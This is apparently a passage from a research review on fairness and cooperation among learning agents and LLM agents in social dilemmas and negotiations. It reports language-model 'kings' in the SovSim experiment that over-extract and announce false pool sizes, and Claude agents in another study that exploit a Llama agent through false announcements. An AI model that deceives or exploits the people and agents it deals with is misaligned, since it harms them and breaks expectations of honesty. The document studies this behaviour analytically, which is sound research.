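The unequal rewards in Coins and Harvest are an especially easy case for scaling because one type's gains and losses are exactly three times the other's, so both types have the same threshold for cooperating. Among agents without a social goal, low-reward ones still fired more than high-reward ones, presumably because the learning method responded differently to small and large rewards.

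The strong–weak donation game is a harder case, in which cooperation itself is worth less to one partner. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the strong player's payoffs range from −0.4 to 0.5 and the weak player's from −0.4 to 1.5. Full cooperation gives them 0.1 and 1.1, which scale to 0.56 and 0.79. The strong player would still appear to be behind, so a strong enough penalty could again encourage it to stop helping.

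An agent also has to estimate its range from its own experience. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly during training, but a settled range may not reflect what an agent could achieve. Suppose an agent could reach 10, but others have always driven it away before it got past 2. If it now has 1.6, its scaled score is 0.8. The agent that drives it away might have 8 out of a best of 10, which gives the same score. The two would then be treated as equal, although one has five times as much as the other because it takes the food. The opposite error can also occur, because one lucky run permanently raises an agent's maximum and makes its ordinary results look poor.

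Scaling also requires a judgement about which differences are acceptable. If high-reward and low-reward agents eat the same number of apples in the same pattern, their scaled scores are equal, although one type earns three times as much. This is closer to the proportional standard of fairness in repeated games than to the equal one. Scaling may be reasonable if the difference in reward reflects a harmless difference in taste, but it is harder to defend if the difference reflects a past injustice, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

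Demir and colleagues also had to make a second judgement, setting the weights by hand for each game. In Coins with unequal rewards, they gave inequity aversion a weight of 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward one. A low-reward agent that takes the wrong coin reduces its partner's reward by 3, while a high-reward agent reduces its partner's by only 1. The harm is equal relative to what each victim earns from a coin. Demir and colleagues mention both advantage and impact as reasons for a larger weight, but here the larger weight went to the agent with the greater advantage, even though its defections did less damage in absolute terms. They suggest that agents could learn the weights in future.

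The experiments combined all three changes, so how much each contributed is also unclear. In Coins, each agent could see the whole grid, so local feedback can't explain the improvement there. The comparison may have favoured the new methods, since the researchers chose separate weights for different types of agent, while the ordinary methods used one setting for all agents.

### Equal returns or equal numbers of apples

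Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, aim for equal returns even when agents have unequal opportunities. Their games include versions of Coins where green coins appear more often than red ones, Cleanup where two agents start near the waste and two start farther away, and Harvest where two agents start near the apples.

Each agent works out which change to its behaviour would raise its own return and which would raise the group's average. If the two changes conflict, it chooses the one that raises the lower return and removes any part of that change that would reduce the other return. An agent that earns less than the average therefore prioritises its own return, while one that earns more prioritises the group's average. Kim and Sycara prove that all returns become equal under certain assumptions, including that these conflicts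 keep occurring while returns are unequal. In their experiments, the method did better than the alternatives on a measure that combines total return with fairness.

Equalizing rewards can reduce the total when opportunities differ. Suppose 12 green and 6 red coins appear, with the usual payoffs. If both agents take only their own coins, the green agent earns 12 and the red agent earns 6. The red agent could equalize the rewards by taking an average of 1.5 green coins, which would leave each agent with 7.5 and reduce the total from 18 to 15. Demir and colleagues' method is meant to preserve cooperation in such a case and leave the gap in place.

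Mohamed and colleagues tested a third approach, in which agents never see each other's rewards. Each agent learns what it earns from each event and assumes that others earn the same. In one experiment, two of five agents in Cleanup earned 2 per apple and the others earned 1. An agent that earns 1 counts everyone's apples as worth 1, so it sees no gap if all eat the same number. This has much the same effect as scaling, without anyone having to estimate a range.

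The table shows the return of the poorest agent, averaged over eight runs. "Benevolence" means that an agent gains when others do well, without any penalty for inequality.

| Social goal | Agents know others' true rewards | Agents judge others by their own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 117 | 224 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 101 |
| Social value orientation | 16 | 121 |

The poorest agent did better in the second column every time, at a similar total return. But the two sets of agents also differed in how they used the information. For example, those in the inequity aversion row took expected future rewards into account only when they judged others by their own. In every group, agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest, so they got about twice the return.

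This experiment doesn't show whether the true rewards would have provoked attacks. Mohamed and colleagues reused settings that had worked for equal agents, with only a weak penalty for being ahead, and they note that a stronger penalty would be a better test. Their method also depends on agents seeing enough of their surroundings. When agents that valued apples equally could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves, the inequity-averse version without memory earned nothing in Cleanup.

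One-sided giving appeared in these experiments even when all the agents had equal rewards and abilities. In Cleanup, five such agents, all benevolent and with full information, collected 1,530 apples, the most of any group shown. But they settled into permanent roles as cleaners and eaters. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

### When differences help

McKee and colleagues found a similar split among agents that cared only about others. Most stood back to let others eat, and a few ended up with nearly all the apples. The researchers also trained mixed populations of 30 agents whose targets varied around an average. Five agents at a time played Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

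| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences helped agents avoid extreme specialisation. But the mixed population that did best in Cleanup differed from the uniform altruists in its average target as well as its diversity, and no uniform population had a target of 75°. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at an average of 45°, where diversity made little difference to returns.

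Differences in learning speed had a clearer effect in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. 2,500 learners play a repeated donation game with each other, in which helping gives the partner twice what the helper loses. Each learner has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects, and it repeatedly adjusts both in whatever direction raises its payoff fastest. The whole population ended up defecting when everyone learned at the same rate, but settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat when rates varied widely around the same average. This strategy nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections.

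At first, learners in both populations became unforgiving, because forgiveness let defectors gain. The next stage depended on how many learners still returned cooperation. Cooperating more lowers a learner's reward by c but raises it by b times the partner's degree of reciprocity, which is the difference between the partner's two probabilities. A learner therefore gains by cooperating more only if this difference is greater than c/b, which is one half in this game. Slow learners that had started out reciprocal were still reciprocal, so faster learners could gain by cooperating with them.

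The slow learners' contribution to cooperation may be hard to maintain. If fast learners had an advantage like that of the responsive learners in Couto and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the variation in learning speed that cooperation relied on could disappear. The population model fixes each learner's rate, so it does not show whether slow learners would survive if their speed could change.

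## Language-model groups with one powerful member

The agents in Coins and Harvest had to learn each game over millions of steps. A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the rules and start playing. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) used such models to test what happens when one member of a group has more power than the rest. In the simulation, SovSim, four copies of the same model draw on a shared pool of money. Unlike some of the learning agents, they get no reward for fairness, and unlike the players in the public goods experiments, they all start with equal wealth. They differ only in who moves last and how much each may take.

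### What it costs to take $3

The pool starts at $120 and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, every agent takes a multiple of $3, normally up to $30, and earns

**(amount taken)/3 + (amount left after everyone has taken)/4**

An agent that takes another $3 earns $1 but loses $0.75 from its quarter of the remainder, so it gains $0.25. The other three agents also lose $0.75 each, and the group as a whole loses $2. If there were only one round, each agent would do best by taking $30 whatever the others did. If all four did this, they would empty the pool and earn $10 each, instead of the $30 each they would have earned by taking nothing.

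After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses for good. A full pool can therefore recover from a loss of $60. If four agents take $15 each, they earn $20 each per round and the pool is full again in the next. Once the group has taken $60 from a full pool, every further $3 that an agent takes leaves $6 less for the next round.

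These rules give a powerful agent a good reason to hold back. Suppose three agents take $12 each and the fourth may take all of the remaining $84. Taking everything earns it $28 and ends the game. Taking $24 earns it $23 and lets the pool refill, so it earns more overall by holding back as long as the others stay moderate for even one more round. The busier forager in the two-forager game had a similar reason to share.

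### Human bosses and kings

SovSim takes its payoffs and roles from a laboratory experiment. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 students into 70 groups of four, and each group played a single round. In some groups, all four members chose at the same time. In others, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" saw what they had taken before choosing under the same $30 limit. A "king" also moved last but could take everything the three "peasants" had left behind.

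Groups of equals earned well above the $40 that purely selfish players would have made. Average earnings were lower with a boss and lower still with a king. In the common-pool game, the drop with a boss could easily have been chance (p = 0.71), but the drop with a king was clear (p < 0.01). Part of the drop with a king came from peasants, who left less in the pool than equals did (p = 0.02).

Other groups played a public goods game with the same possible payoffs, in which each person began with $10 of their own and contributions tripled in value. A king could seize what the peasants had contributed. Peasants left similar amounts for the king in both versions, but kings took much less when the peasants had contributed the money. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since a peasant who contributes has done the king a favour, while one who takes from a common pool has left the king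 with less than there was at the start.

### Eleven models in the same roles

Borah ran the common-pool game with equals, with a boss and with a king, and added a fourth condition in which only the king sees the pool's true size. The king announces a figure, which may be false, and the peasants use it to decide how much to take.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds. The last column gives the average share of the remaining pool that the king took in each round of the ordinary king game.

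| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool's size | Share taken by the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
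| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| All runs | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 | |

Compared with groups of equals, the average model's survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who announced the pool's size. Emptying the pool in the last round did not count as failure. Groups of equals using Llama, Grok or Gemini earned exactly $920, the total four agents make by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the twelfth.

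Some kings left themselves and everyone else worse off by taking too much. With $78 left in the pool, a GPT-4o-mini king took $72 to maximise its payoff. It earned $25.50, and the pool collapsed. Taking $18 would have earned it $21 and refilled the pool. GPT-4o-mini groups with a king earned an average of $42 in total, while each member of a group of equals earned about $258.

The models could solve the problem when asked about it directly. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount on all 50 questions of one test, and all six models that Borah tested chose a sustainable plan over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. Being able to identify the better plan evidently did not ensure that a model followed it as king.

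Across the eleven models, the pool tended to last fewer rounds when the boss or king took a larger share (correlation −0.86). Some of this is arithmetic, because whatever the leader takes comes out of the pool. The subordinates may also matter, since kings using Llama, GPT-5 and o3 took similar shares, but their groups lasted an average of 2, 3.8 and 7.2 rounds.

### Who made room for whom

GPT-5 groups survived every run with a boss and none with a king. With a boss, the pool lasted because the workers took only about $9 each, while the boss took about $30 in every round. Together they took about $57, which a full pool can replace. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 per round and each worker earns $18.75, which is less than the $20 everyone would earn if all four took $15.

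Under a king, the GPT-5 subordinates no longer held back to offset the powerful member's take. Peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount on 64% of their turns, compared with 8% for workers. In the first round, the peasants took about $16 each and the king about $26. This shrank the pool, though nobody had tried to empty it. Two people read samples of the agents' written reasoning and classed 90% of the GPT-5 workers' reasoning as cooperative, but only 35% of the peasants'. Some peasants reasoned that cooperation was futile when the king had no limit. Human peasants and subordinate capuchins also contributed less when a partner could take the proceeds.

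In Gemini's groups, the king had the power to take everything but did most of the giving, by leaving money for the peasants. Every peasant took more than an equal share in every round, which adds up to at least $54 when the pool is full. To keep the pool close to full, the king had to limit itself to about $6 a round, and it took more than an equal share in only one round out of 12.

GPT-4o's kings took moderate amounts until the last round. In round 11, one king wrote that it was holding back to keep the pool healthy. In round 12, the same king wrote that sustainability no longer mattered, and kings in these runs took about $75. The peasants also reasoned in the last round that there was no future left to protect.

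Human kings in the experiment by Cox and colleagues took an average of about $48 out of roughly $70. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini all took less, Llama took somewhat more ($60), and GPT-4o-mini took much more ($73). Borah gives the human figure as $18.16 and therefore describes GPT-4o, which took an average of $17.40 in the first round, as the closest to human kings. But Cox and colleagues plotted kings' choices as $30 minus the amount taken, so $18.16 is how far the average king went past the $30 limit. Comparing the models with people also favours the models, since the human kings had no later rounds to protect. GPT-4o's last round is a closer match to their situation.

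### Limits and false announcements

The $30 limit made a large difference. Borah matched 30 runs with a boss to 30 runs with a king, using the six models in the main study. The group with a boss lasted longer in 22 pairs, and the group with a king lasted longer in one.

False announcements did less additional damage. In the same six models, kings gave a wrong figure, usually too low, in 108 of 115 rounds. The pool lasted an average of 0.7 fewer rounds than with an ordinary king, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.34). However, payoffs became less equal, and the king's share of the remaining pool rose by about nine percentage points. The effect was far larger for Gemini, which was not among the six. Its groups lasted all 12 rounds with an ordinary king but only three with one who made announcements.

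The instructions may have encouraged some of this behaviour, because they stated that kings could take everything and that an announcement need not be true. Borah tested whether the word "king" was responsible by calling the agents A and D instead. GPT-4o groups still survived every run and GPT-4o-mini groups still collapsed almost at once, but the instructions continued to state the powerful agent's rights.

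### How much five runs can show

Five runs per condition is a small sample, and Borah set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. In several conditions, all five runs produced the same total payoff, so five survivals out of five may be little more informative than one. At a temperature of 0.6 or 0.9, GPT-4o groups with a king survived four runs out of five. GPT-4o-mini groups with a king collapsed at every temperature.

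The evidence for an effect of power is stronger for the models taken together than for any single model. In an analysis of 120 runs that accounted for differences between the six main models, a boss shortened the pool's life by 3.2 rounds and a king by 6.9 (p < 0.001 for both). No comparison between conditions was statistically significant for GPT-4o, o3 or o4-mini alone.

Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may behave differently. They will not necessarily do better, since GPT-5 did worse with a king than the older GPT-4o. SovSim's peasants also could not talk to each other, punish the king or leave, and being able to do any of these might have helped them restrain the king.

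Power in SovSim comes entirely from the order of moves and the right to take more. Since every agent in a group runs on the same model, a GPT-5 king is no more skilful than its peasants. Testing the effect of unequal skill requires putting different models in the same group.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods as agreed in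 one of the all-Opus runs.

In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent (p = 0.001). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more (p = 0.030) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015), compared with a median price of $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented its owner and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did. The estimated price advantages may be too high, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have found better opportunities.

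People with the weaker agent seemed not to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. An exploited partner who can't see the disadvantage has no reason to object or to look for someone else.

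*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested unequal skill under tighter control. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargain over how many units the buyer will order and the total price. Only the buyer knows whether customers' demand will be high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal. Liang and Xu ran 240 negotiations with GPT-5.2 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 240 with the roles reversed, then compared them with negotiations between two copies of the same model.

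| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 took about 59% of the profit against the weaker GPT-5-mini. Skill mattered more against a weak opponent. Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by about ten percentage points when GPT-5-mini was selling, but by less than three when GPT-5.2 was. As a seller, GPT-5.2 also held out longer, reaching a deal in 2.46 rounds on average, compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini.

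Every unequal pair of models reached a deal, and these pairs achieved 96.8% of the possible joint profit, about the same as equal pairs (96.1%). The weaker model still did better with a deal than without one, so it had a reason to accept a smaller share. But each negotiation covered a single contract, so the experiment does not show whether the weaker model would keep accepting such terms from a regular partner.

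Patience had a larger effect than skill. The instructions gave each side a discount factor, w, and disclosed both values to both sides. In pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when its w was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26% when the values were reversed. A patient player, with a high w, loses less by waiting, so it can refuse more offers.

Models that were good at finding profitable deals did not always get a large share of the profit when they bargained with other companies' models. In 1,440 negotiations between leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller, although it had achieved 98.7% of the possible joint profit when bargaining with itself. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

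When Liang and Xu paired models with copies of themselves, the three least capable models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them, while the three most capable models never agreed to such contracts.

Such mistakes can keep exploitation going in repeated games too. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of different models announce their moves before making them. In one game, based on diners who split a restaurant bill, each player gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. A Llama model in a group with a Claude majority earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. If everyone had ordered the expensive dish, each would have earned 2.00. The paper attributes the gap to Llama's trust in the other agents' often false announcements. In the other four games, the gaps were at most 0.45. A player who keeps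 believing false promises may go on giving to a partner who only takes, even in a strict prisoner's dilemma.
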